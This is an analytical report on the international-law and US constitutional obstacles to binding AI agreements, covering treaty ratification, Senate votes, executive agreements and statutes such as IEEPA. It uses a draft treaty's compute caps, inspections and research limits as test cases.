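# Constitutional and domestic legal obstacles to binding international AI agreements

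## What makes an AI agreement binding, and five obligations to test

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a promise between states about how they, and the companies and researchers on their territory, will build or use the technology. Proposals range from a hotline for accidents to a ban on the largest training runs. Most debate about them concerns whether rival governments would sign and whether anyone could detect violations. National law is a separate obstacle, because a country's constitution determines who may commit the state to an agreement, how that commitment becomes a rule that companies must obey, and which acts are beyond the government's power even if a treaty requires them.

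The difficulty is greater for AI than it was for most nuclear arms control. A government that promises to scrap its own missiles can order its soldiers to do it. But private companies run most of the large data centres and train most of the leading models, so a government that promises to limit training needs law to control people who do not work for it.

### When a promise binds

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, sets out the basic rules on agreements between states. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". Whether a text is a treaty therefore depends on whether the states meant to create legal obligations, not on whether its title calls it an agreement, a memorandum or a joint statement. If they did not, the text is a non-binding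 instrument, and a government that ignores it loses trust but does not break the law.

American usage is narrower, which causes a lot of confusion. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that American lawyers generally keep the word "treaty" for agreements that have the Senate's consent. They call other binding agreements "executive agreements", although both kinds create obligations towards foreign states. "Binding agreement" is the neutral term for both.

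Few binding AI agreements exist in late 2026. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in 2024, but the G7's Hiroshima Process and the AI summit declarations are political commitments. At the national level, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) likewise found only 22 percent of the relevant provisions in binding law.

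Signing a treaty usually shows that a government accepts the text and intends to ratify it, but rarely binds the state to the treaty's obligations. The state consents to be bound later, through the formal act of ratification, and the time between the two steps allows parliament to vote. The obligations begin when the treaty enters into force. Treaties normally set their own condition for this, such as a minimum number of ratifications. Without one, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention delays entry into force until every negotiating state has consented to be bound. States can also agree to skip ratification and be bound by signature alone, which is faster but worries legislatures because it removes the time for a vote between signature and ratification.

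A signature subject to ratification still has some legal effect. Under Article 18, the signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. Suppose a government signed a cap on AI training and, before ratifying it, encouraged its companies to rush through training runs that the cap would prohibit. Other signatories would have a fair complaint under Article 18, even though the cap did not yet apply.

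### Bound abroad, unable to perform at home

Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 requires each party to perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a party may not invoke its internal law to justify failing to perform. A government therefore cannot excuse a breach on the grounds that its parliament refused to pass the necessary statute, a court struck the statute down, or a province would not cooperate.

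The United States signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it. According to Mulligan, American courts and the executive branch nonetheless treat much of it as a statement of customary international law, the rules that grow out of states' consistent practice. But Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, told a Senate committee in 2016 that the Senate believes the Convention departs from custom in important respects.

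Article 46 provides the only exception to Article 27, a narrow one. A state may argue that its consent was invalid because the person who gave it broke a domestic rule on competence to conclude treaties. The rule must be of fundamental importance and the violation must be "manifest", meaning objectively evident to any state acting in good faith and in line with normal practice. Under Article 7, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers represent their countries without having to show written authority, so foreign governments can ordinarily rely on their authority to give consent.

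Nigeria relied on this exception before the International Court of Justice and lost. It argued that a maritime boundary declaration signed by its head of state and Cameroon's in 1975 lacked the ratification that Nigerian constitutional law required. In 2002 the court accepted that rules on authority to sign treaties are of fundamental importance, but held that the violation was not manifest and that states have no general duty to follow legal and constitutional developments in other countries.

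If an American president accepted an AI training cap without going to the Senate, the United States would probably have no better excuse. Mulligan notes that the United States makes most of its international commitments outside the Senate procedure, so a Chinese negotiator could plausibly reply that the president's acceptance had not looked unusual.

Article 46 also gives a state little help when the content of a treaty conflicts with its constitution. As worded, the article covers rules about competence to conclude treaties, whereas guarantees of free speech or property limit what a government may do to people, not who may sign. Lawyers can argue for a broader reading of "competence", but they would still have to show that other states should have noticed the violation.

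Many treaty provisions are not self-executing, meaning that American courts cannot apply them until Congress legislates. If the United States ratified such a provision, obliging it to stop all training above a certain size, and Congress passed no statute, federal prosecutors would have no offence to charge when a company in Texas started a prohibited run. The United States would still be in breach of the treaty. It would also be in breach if Congress did legislate but a court then held the statute unconstitutional.

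### Three questions for any commitment

Three questions bring these problems to light before a government signs:

- Who may consent on behalf of the state? The answer may be a president alone, a president with a legislature, or, in Europe, the Union and its member states together.
- What gives the promise domestic effect? In some countries a ratified treaty becomes law directly. In others, a company can ignore it until parliament passes a statute.
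- What may no treaty do? Constitutions protect individual rights, and often the powers of regions or of the legislature itself, against agreements with foreigners.

The leading American authority on the limits of treaties is *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Clarice Covert killed her husband, a US Air Force sergeant, at an airbase in England. An executive agreement with Britain allowed American military courts to try servicemen's families for crimes committed there, and a court-martial convicted her of murder without the jury she would have had in a civilian court. The Supreme Court ruled six to two that the military had no power to try her. Justice Hugo Black wrote that no agreement with a foreign nation can give Congress, or any other branch, power free from the Constitution's restraints.

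Only three other justices joined Black's plurality opinion, so its broad statement about treaties lacked a majority in 1957. Justices Frankfurter and Harlan supplied the remaining votes on a narrower ground, limited to civilian dependants facing a possible death sentence in peacetime. The lack of a majority matters little now, because a majority of the Court quoted the statement as well established in *Boos v. Barry* (1988), a free speech case, and Mulligan ranks self-executing treaties below the Constitution without qualification.

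*Reid* protects people inside the American legal system, but it does not release the United States from its obligations to other states, because Article 27 still applies. A careful government therefore deals with the conflict in advance, either by negotiating a constitutional exception into the text or by ratifying with a reservation, a statement limiting its own obligations. Article 19 of the Vienna Convention rules out reservations that the treaty prohibits or that are incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose, so a state could hardly join a research ban while reserving the right to publish everything.

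### Five sample obligations

Whether a constitution permits an AI treaty depends largely on what the treaty requires. Five obligations cover most of what such a treaty might require: a cap on training compute, limits on publishing research and model weights, inspection of private facilities, binding decisions by an international body, and incident notification.

The first four obligations come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a November 2025 draft of fifteen treaty articles with commentary. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards AI far more capable than humans as a threat to human survival. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards such systems,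 possibly for decades. The agreement would have unlimited duration, with a right to withdraw on twelve months' notice. They call their numbers best guesses, expect governments to spread the contents over several agreements, and concede that the political will is missing. The draft's severity makes it useful for legal analysis, since a milder text would not test many of the constitutional limits.

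The training cap is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, and the total number of operations measures how much computation, or "compute", the training used. Under the draft, states must prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. For models that already exist when the agreement takes effect, the ceiling on further training is 10^23 FLOP.

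Sixteen H100s, the Nvidia AI chips that Scher and colleagues use as their yardstick, perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 useful operations a second under realistic but favourable conditions. At that rate they reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 FLOP in about two years. They cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would seldom come near the limits, but AI companies would reach them immediately. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the cap, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP. A domestic law to enforce the cap would therefore have to stop an established business. It would also need to follow the draft's technical definitions closely, including a safeguard in the FLOP-counting rule against developers who change number formats to reduce the total.

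The draft limits research because a fixed cap on computation weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had once required about 8 × 10^25. The draft restricts work on more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. A technical body sorts this work into "controlled" research, which states must monitor, and "prohibited" research, which they must stop. States must also not assist or share prohibited research, including by teaching or publishing. Narrower applications such as medical diagnosis remain unrestricted.

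The draft has no clause on releasing model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public. The sample obligation adds a limit on new releases, because anyone who downloads a powerful model's weights can run the model without repeating the training.

Inspection would bring foreign officials onto private premises. Within 120 days, every cluster of chips with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s must be in a facility the state has declared to the technical body. Companies may keep their chips but must accept continuous on-site checks, which can include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. The United States and China must both agree to a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, after which the host state has 24 hours to grant access. Each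 country could face up to twenty of these a year. The draft also contemplates interviewing researchers and placing American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations.

Binding decisions by an international body raise a different kind of problem, because a state consents in advance to rules that others may write later. The director-general of the technical body could immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, approved it. Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and the two together can amend the whole agreement. Other parties have neither power, a sharp departure from the default in Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, under which an amendment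 does not bind a party that has not accepted it.

The veto only partly solves the problem, even for the United States. The country could block a threshold it opposed, but the draft doesn't specify which American official would cast the veto, and a threshold that Congress had written into a statute could change without a vote in Congress. Foreign decisions would also directly affect individual companies. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, so a Chinese official could block a project in California.

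Incident notification is the mildest of the five obligations and the closest to current practice. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, alongside a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which describe the channel in almost the same words, except that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where Beijing writes "AI". Neither passage requires the governments to report anything. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that the kinds of incident and notification remained unclear, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, observed that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

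The sample obligation would strengthen that channel with a legal duty to inform the other state of a serious AI incident within a fixed time. A government could meet it for its own military and civilian systems by instructing its officials. Incidents inside private laboratories are harder to cover, because a government can pass on only what it knows, and a company may have strong commercial reasons to keep quiet unless a statute requires it to report.

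## The two-thirds vote in the United States Senate

The US Constitution describes only one way to make a treaty. Under Article II, the president makes it with the "Advice and Consent of the Senate", provided that two-thirds of the senators present agree. Presidents have since developed other routes to international agreements, including approval by simple majorities in both houses. But most of the major nuclear arms treaties with Moscow went through the Senate, and many senators would see a cap on AI training as arms control.

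### From negotiation to ratification

If a president wanted to agree on such a cap with China, the president alone would conduct the negotiations. George Washington went to the Senate in person in August 1789 to ask for advice on a treaty, but the senators sent the question to a committee, and he never tried again. *The Treaty Clause*, by the law professor Michael Ramsey for the Heritage Foundation, tells this story and notes that later presidents followed Washington's example. As a result, the governments have usually signed a treaty before senators vote on it.

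After a treaty is signed, the president must send it to the Senate but faces no deadline for doing so. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. A year earlier, senators had voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any climate agreement that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. An AI agreement that bound American companies but not Chinese ones would probably meet the same response.

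The treaty then goes to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that the committee may report it to the full Senate, with or without a favourable recommendation, or take no action. Unlike a bill, a treaty does not expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so it can wait for decades. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea reached the Senate in 1994. The committee backed it in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate never voted on it. By July 2012, 34 Republican senators had declared their opposition, exactly enough to defeat it. Even uncontroversial treaties can be slow. The Senate approved a tax treaty with Chile by 95 to 2 in June 2023, eleven years after President Obama sent it to them.

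Once the committee reports a treaty, the majority leader normally decides when to bring it to the floor. If the Congress ends before the Senate has finished, the treaty goes back to the committee, which must report it again. On the floor, senators can first amend the text itself. They then consider the resolution of ratification, the motion by which the Senate gives its consent, and can attach conditions to it. Amendments and conditions need only a simple majority, while the final vote needs two-thirds. Opponents can filibuster, but ending debate takes 60 votes, fewer than the treaty itself would normally need, so a filibuster mainly delays the vote.

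After the Senate consents, the president must still ratify the treaty before it can bind the United States. The president may decline if the Senate's conditions are unacceptable.

Defeat is not always final either. In March 1983 the Republican leader moved to reconsider a vote that had defeated two protocols on airline liability. The U.S. Senate's *Executive Calendar* (1984) still listed the protocols in January 1984, and the Senate consented to one of them in 1998.

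### The Senate of January 2027

If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes and 34 can block it. Because the two-thirds requirement applies only to senators who vote, a treaty passes whenever the yes votes are at least double the no votes. Persuading one opponent not to vote therefore helps as much as finding two more supporters.

Hanson (2026), in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, reported that Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate that meets in January 2027, including two senators who caucus with the party. If all 56 supported an AI treaty and everyone voted, eleven of the 44 Republicans would have to join them to reach two-thirds. The 56 would also be enough without Republican votes if sixteen Republicans were absent, because they would then be two-thirds of the 84 senators present.

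Nobody knows whether all 56 would support one. In September 2026, seventeen Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wrote to President Trump before his summit with Xi Jinping. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), they wanted common rules for developing, testing and using advanced AI, asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, and cited arms control with the Soviet Union as a precedent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes their request for "technological verification of any agreed upon terms". A pause would resemble the training cap, and verification could well require inspections. But the summit produced only the communication channel for incidents.

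Seventeen votes are about a quarter of what a treaty needs, and no Republican signed the letter. The letter is also weak evidence of how even its signatories would vote, because they endorsed the idea of an agreement, without a specific text to consider.

The Democratic leadership has other priorities. Chuck Schumer defeated Van Hollen for majority leader on 1 December (ABC News, *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). In September, he had pressed Trump to restrict China's access to advanced chips. During the leadership contest, Senator Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked both candidates for a plan to regulate AI from the first day, in a letter released by his office (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves autonomously, and a special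 Senate committee on AI, but did not mention a treaty.

The president is the more immediate obstacle, since the Senate cannot vote on a treaty that he does not submit. A Greek news article, Enikos' *Politico* (2026), reports that Trump had just rejected the idea of limiting AI development in a statement at the United Nations. His term runs until January 2029, so it covers the entire new Congress.

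### Does the threshold rule out an AI treaty?

A pessimist could argue as follows:

1. A binding agreement on something as important as AI must go through the Senate as a treaty.
2. Neither party can supply two-thirds of the Senate by itself.
3. The parties are so divided over international commitments that the minority party will withhold the missing votes.
4. The United States therefore cannot accept a binding AI agreement.

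No party has held 67 Senate seats since the Democrats did in 1965 and 1966, so the claim about party strength is sound. The claim that an agreement needs a two-thirds Senate vote is doubtful, because simple majorities in both houses can approve one instead. The claim about the minority party can be tested against past votes.

| Treaty | Year | Vote | Yes votes needed | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
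| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 74–26 | 67 | 29 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1999 | 48–51 | 66 | 4 |
| New START, on US and Russian nuclear forces | 2010 | 71–26 | 65 | 13 |
| Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities | 2012 | 61–38 | 66 | 8 |
| Kigali Amendment, on refrigerant gases that warm the climate | 2022 | 69–27 | 64 | 21 |

Three of the five treaties won more than the eleven Republican votes an AI treaty would need in 2027. The New START vote is the closest numerical match, because the Democratic caucus then had 58 members, all of whom voted yes. So the minority party does sometimes provide the necessary votes. But the table favors successful treaties, because leaders rarely call a vote they expect to lose. The Law of the Sea convention, for example, does not appear in it.

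All five votes took place under Democratic presidents. A Republican president might win over more Republican senators, as Ronald Reagan did with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Reagan signed it with the Soviet Union in December 1987, and a Democratic-controlled Senate approved it by 93 to 5 the following May, even though the treaty allowed Soviet inspectors onto American sites. If Trump changed his mind about limits on AI, a Republican president and a Democratic Senate could be a favourable combination for a treaty.

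A treaty's subject also affects its chances in the Senate. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Kigali Amendment both regulate private companies, as an AI treaty would, but much of the affected industry supported them. American chemical producers stood to lose exports if the United States stayed outside the weapons convention, which restricts trade with non-members. A 2020 statute already required a similar reduction in the gases that Kigali covers, so ratification added little to what companies had to do at home.

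A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have neither advantage today. Leading AI companies would lose their main way of building better models, and restrictions on selling chips to non-members would be a weak threat to the United States, whose companies design most of the best chips. The Kigali precedent suggests that a treaty would be easier to approve if Congress had already passed a domestic limit on training.

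Climate policy is also a warning of what could happen if AI became a more partisan issue. The American Institute of Physics's bill summary, *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026), lists 23 Republican co-sponsors and no Democrats for a bill that would require the Senate's consent before the United States joins any international climate agreement. Insisting on a Senate vote gives opponents of such agreements a way to stop them.

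A binding AI treaty could therefore still win two-thirds of the Senate, but a strict one is very unlikely to without a president who wants it and at least some support from the industry. A treaty on incident notification is far more plausible because it would cost companies little and Trump has already accepted the channel it would build on.

### Buying votes with conditions

Senators who dislike part of a treaty can ask for changes in exchange for their support. Besides reservations, which the other party must accept, Mulligan lists understandings, which record how the United States interprets a provision without altering it, and declarations, which state the Senate's position on a related matter. The Senate can also impose procedural requirements, such as a report or certification from the president. The president must accept all of these conditions to ratify the treaty.

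The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how the bargaining works. President Clinton submitted it to the Senate in 1993, but Jesse Helms, who became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee in 1995, opposed it, and its supporters abandoned a planned vote in 1996 because they feared losing. In 1997 the two sides agreed on 28 conditions, including one about searches of private property. Helms's resolution contained five more conditions that supporters considered fatal to the treaty, one of which would have delayed ratification until Russia ratified. Supporters removed all five by simple majority votes, and the Senate then approved the treaty with seven votes to spare.

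Some of the 28 conditions weakened the inspection system. One required the president to certify that no chemical sample taken in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory for analysis. If other countries did the same, international inspectors would have to rely on laboratories in the state they were inspecting. Senators could attach a similar condition to an AI treaty, for instance that no computer logs or code leave the country. China would probably claim the same right, and American inspectors would then have less evidence for detecting Chinese violations.

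Another condition required the president to submit any amendment of the convention to the Senate. A similar condition would be a serious problem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, which depends on quick changes to its training thresholds. If senators applied it to those changes, a new threshold could need 67 votes.

Reservations are especially awkward in a treaty with a single partner, because they amount to a counter-offer that the partner may or may not accept. Mulligan notes that Britain ratified the Jay Treaty without objecting after the Senate insisted in 1795 on suspending an article that restricted American trade with the British West Indies. China would be less likely to accept a reservation that exempted American military training runs from the cap, at least without an exemption of its own.

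A president can also seek senators' votes by promising spending outside the treaty. To win votes for New START, the Obama administration promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear weapons complex. Jon Kyl, the Republican senator who had bargained hardest for the money, voted against the treaty anyway. In an AI negotiation, senators might demand more spending on military AI, which would leave the treaty's text unchanged but work against its purpose.

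Concessions do not win over senators who object to international supervision as such. The 2012 resolution on the disabilities convention included reservations on federalism and private conduct, and supporters argued that the convention would require no change in American law. The resolution still fell five votes short, partly because opponents feared that a UN committee, which could only make recommendations, would interfere with parents who taught their children at home. An international body that could block a training run in California would give such senators a much stronger argument.

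### The case for a high threshold

The framers made treaties hard to approve on purpose. Under the Articles of Confederation, which preceded the Constitution, a treaty needed the approval of nine of the thirteen states. In the mid-1780s Spain offered good trade terms if the Americans gave up their demand for access to the Mississippi through New Orleans. The northern states, which had a majority in Congress, wanted the trade, but the southern states needed the river and had enough votes to block the deal. According to the Heritage Foundation essay, this episode encouraged the framers to keep a supermajority requirement. James Wilson of Pennsylvania objected that the requirement would let a minority control the majority, and a motion to require only a majority of the whole Senate failed by six votes to five.

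Ramsey's main argument for the rule is that Congress can repeal an unwise statute, whereas an unwise treaty continues to bind the country abroad. This applies strongly to a training cap with no end date, based on numbers its own drafters call best guesses. The burden would also fall mostly on the states with the most AI companies and data centres, much as the burden of the Spanish deal would have fallen on the South.

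The senators who block a treaty need not represent the people it would hurt. Thirty-four senators are enough to block one, and they could all come from the seventeen least populous states, which together have less than 8 percent of the country's population.

Another argument is that a treaty with support from both parties should survive a change of president, but the record is mixed. The Senate approved the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences by 88 to 2, but George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002, and Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019, both without a Senate vote. Still, each treaty had been in force for about thirty years by then, much longer than any training threshold chosen today is likely to remain useful.

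## Executive agreements and non-binding pledges

The United States makes most of its binding international agreements without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments*, an extract from a 2026 American Law Institute draft, counts 60 Article II treaties and 27 executive agreements in the country's first fifty years under the Constitution. For 1939 to 1989, it counts 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements, about seventeen for every treaty. By 2015, the Congressional Research Service put the totals since 1789 at more than 18,500 executive agreements and roughly 1,100 treaties. Presidents have used the Senate procedure even less in recent years.

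### Four forms of commitment

A congressional-executive agreement has the approval of ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress. Congress can give that approval in advance, through a statute that authorises a type of agreement, or afterwards, by voting on a finished text. A sole executive agreement rests only on the president's own constitutional powers, such as command of the armed forces. Presidents also make some agreements under treaties that the Senate has already approved. All of these agreements bind the United States under international law.

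Sole executive agreements get a lot of attention but are fairly rare. The ALI Adviser cites a study of international agreements from 1946 to 1972, which found that 88.3 percent were based at least partly on a statute, 6.2 percent on a treaty and 5.5 percent on the president's powers alone.

| Form | Source of authority | Force inside the United States | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | President and two-thirds of the senators voting | Federal law if self-executing; otherwise it needs a statute | Binds until the country withdraws |
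| Congressional-executive agreement | A statute, passed before or after negotiation | Companies must obey the statute | Binds until withdrawal; the statute remains until Congress repeals it |
| Sole executive agreement | The president's constitutional powers | Courts have enforced a few, mostly on financial claims | Binds until withdrawal, but has no statute behind it |
| Non-binding instrument | The president's power to conduct diplomacy | None; officials rely on existing statutes | Either side can stop without breaking the law |

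Real commitments often mix these forms. *From Treaties to International Commitments* (Galbraith 2017) gives several examples from the Obama years. The Basel III standards for banks are non-binding, but American regulators turned them into rules under existing banking statutes. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was also non-binding, and Obama could carry out the American side with powers Congress had already delegated. The Paris Agreement on climate change is binding, but he joined it without a specific vote in Congress because he would have lost one.

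American negotiators in Paris kept the emissions targets voluntary so that the president could join the agreement without Senate approval. In the final hours, they had "shall" changed to "should" in a sentence about developed countries' targets. An AI agreement could copy this design, with a binding duty to report large training runs and a voluntary ceiling on their size. Such an agreement would be much weaker than the training cap in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, but a president might be able to join it without Senate approval.

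### Can a majority vote replace the two-thirds vote?

Scholars have argued since the 1940s over whether Congress can approve by simple majorities any international agreement that the Senate could approve as a treaty. They call this the interchangeability debate.

A bill approving an AI agreement would normally need 60 Senate votes to end debate, so the 56 members of the Democratic caucus in 2027 would need four Republicans instead of the eleven a treaty would require. Congress could also remove the filibuster in advance, as it has done for trade. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) describes how this worked under trade promotion authority, which expired in 2021. Congress set negotiating objectives and required regular consultation, and in return it promised a fast vote on a single bill that approved the agreement and enacted the implementing legislation.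 The Senate passed the North American Free Trade Agreement under an earlier version of this procedure in 1993 by 61 to 38, a vote that fell short of the two-thirds majority required for a treaty.

Hathaway's *Treaties' End* (2008), the most ambitious defence of the majority route, argued that Congress should approve nearly all international agreements this way. The House gets a vote, a small group of senators cannot block the agreement, and Congress rarely needs to pass a separate implementing statute. Congress can also use the approving statute to set stricter limits on withdrawal, which makes the promise more credible to other countries. Hathaway found almost no parallel abroad for the American treaty procedure, since most countries approve international law the same way as domestic law.

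Hathaway regards a congressional-executive agreement as an adequate substitute for a treaty only if Congress approves the negotiated text. A statute that simply authorised the president to make AI agreements would not meet her standard.

Laurence Tribe of Harvard made the main case against interchangeability in *Taking Text and Structure Seriously* (1995). He argued that the two-thirds rule would constrain nobody if majorities in both houses could approve any agreement, and that courts should not read a clause of the Constitution so that it has no effect. He also relied on Article I, Section 10, which forbids the states to make any "treaty" but allows them to make an "agreement or compact" with a foreign power if Congress consents. The different words imply that some agreements are important enough to count as treaties, and Tribe thought these must go to the Senate, where each state has an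 equal vote.

Tribe was attacking Bruce Ackerman and David Golove's defence of the trade agreement. Golove replied in 1998 that the Constitution describes one way to make treaties but does not call it the only way to make agreements, and that Congress has its own power to regulate foreign commerce. Peter Spiro took a middle position in 2001. He gave decisive weight to what the president and Congress have accepted over time, and they have accepted approval by majority vote much more readily for trade than for arms control or human rights.

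Hathaway's survey of practice does not fully support either side. The government uses one form almost exclusively in some fields and either form in others, with no convincing reason for the pattern. She also quotes Louis Henkin, a leading scholar of foreign relations law, who generally accepted that the forms were interchangeable but expected doubts if a president relied on majority approval in Congress for a major alliance or a disarmament agreement.

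Courts are unlikely to decide whether an AI agreement must be a treaty. In 2001 a federal appeals court dismissed a claim that the North American trade agreement should have been one, because it considered the choice of procedure a political question. Tribe's reading of the text is serious, but government practice has not followed it. An AI agreement that mainly regulates companies would also resemble a trade agreement, and trade is where majority approval by Congress is most firmly established. Congress could reasonably approve a training cap on private developers that way.

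Congress cannot force an unwilling president to negotiate an international agreement. A federal appeals court refused to enforce a statute that ordered the Secretary of State to start negotiations on protecting sea turtles, holding that the requirement violated the separation of powers. Congress can recommend talks on AI or promise a fast vote on the result, but the executive branch has to conduct the negotiations.

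### What a president could agree to now

The usual test for whether a president can make an AI agreement without waiting for Congress comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three.

Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has become more influential than the opinion of the Court. He thought a president's power depends on what Congress has done. It is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. When Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the circumstances may decide the case. When the action conflicts with the will of Congress, presidential power is at its "lowest ebb", and the president wins only if the Constitution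 puts the matter beyond Congress's control. Truman lost on this last ground because Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided not to.

*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) shows how much a president can do when Congress tolerates it. To free the American hostages in Tehran, Jimmy Carter agreed to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering company, had sued over roughly $3.4 million that it said Iran owed for work on a nuclear power project, and had obtained court orders freezing Iranian property to secure payment.

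The Supreme Court upheld the agreement. A statute allowed the president to cancel the freezing orders and send the assets back. No statute allowed him to suspend the lawsuits, but presidents had settled claims against foreign countries for almost two centuries, and Congress had passed laws that assumed they could. The justices stressed that their decision was narrow. The decision would not help a president much with a training cap, because presidents have no comparable tradition of promising foreign governments to restrict what American companies may compute.

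Existing statutes are a better foundation, though none covers the whole draft. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive branch control exports of goods, software and technology for national security and foreign policy reasons, and is broad enough to cover chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A president could promise other governments to keep such controls in place. The United States already coordinates its export lists with 41 other countries through the non-binding Wassenaar Arrangement.

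Export law can also cover unpublished model weights that a company sends abroad, and even technical information that it shares with a foreign employee in California. But current regulations exclude published information, and a company that trains a model in Texas for American customers has not exported anything.

The Defense Production Act, which helps the government secure industrial supplies, also lets it demand information from companies. The Biden administration used this power in an October 2023 executive order to require reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The same power could support a duty to report AI incidents. But Congress renews the act only for limited periods, so an agreement that depended on it could lose its domestic legal basis if the act lapsed.

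### The tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which Carter relied on in handling Iranian assets, looks more promising for a strict agreement because its language is broad. Once the president declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes at least substantially from abroad, the act allows him to regulate or prohibit many transactions involving property in which a foreigner has an interest.

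Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in 2025 to impose tariffs, citing drug trafficking and trade deficits. The Supreme Court rejected the tariffs by six to three on 20 February 2026 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The Court held that the act gives the president no authority to impose tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). The power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to tax them. By then, the government had collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

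Chief Justice Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, which presumes that Congress does not delegate decisions of great economic or political importance in vague language. The executive branch must therefore point to clear authorisation. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. The Regulatory Review calls the doctrine "more tenuous" after the decision, and these divisions give that view some support.

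A president who tried to enforce a training cap under IEEPA would avoid the specific problem with the tariffs, because the act does mention prohibiting transactions. A ban on renting American computing power to Chinese companies would probably survive. A general ban on domestic training is much harder to defend, because many runs would involve no foreign property unless a court accepted that a foreign shareholder or supplier was enough. Congress also exempted information and informational materials from the act, so it is a poor basis for stopping people from publishing research.

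Even if "foreign interest" were read more loosely, the justices who applied the major questions doctrine would still have to accept that reading. It would be strange for Congress to have put the power to halt one of the country's most valuable industries in a statute written for sanctions. The three justices who declined to apply the doctrine would not necessarily be easier to persuade, since they also refused to read the act as authorizing tariffs. The training cap therefore needs new legislation, whatever form the international agreement takes.

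### Limits on the armed forces

For military AI, Congress has already specified the procedure. Section 2573 of Title 22 of the US Code, which dates from the 1961 statute that created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, requires either an Article II treaty or further legislation for any action that would oblige the United States to reduce or limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". A president who made such a binding agreement alone would be acting against the will of Congress, the situation in which Jackson thought presidential power was weakest. The president could argue that the section restricts only actions taken under a statute, not the president's constitutional powers, but that would be a risky basis for an arms control agreement.

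Richard Nixon used the legislative option in 1972. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) with the Soviet Union produced a treaty on missile defences and a five-year Interim Agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Nixon sent the treaty to the Senate and asked both houses to approve the Interim Agreement by joint resolution, which they did in September.

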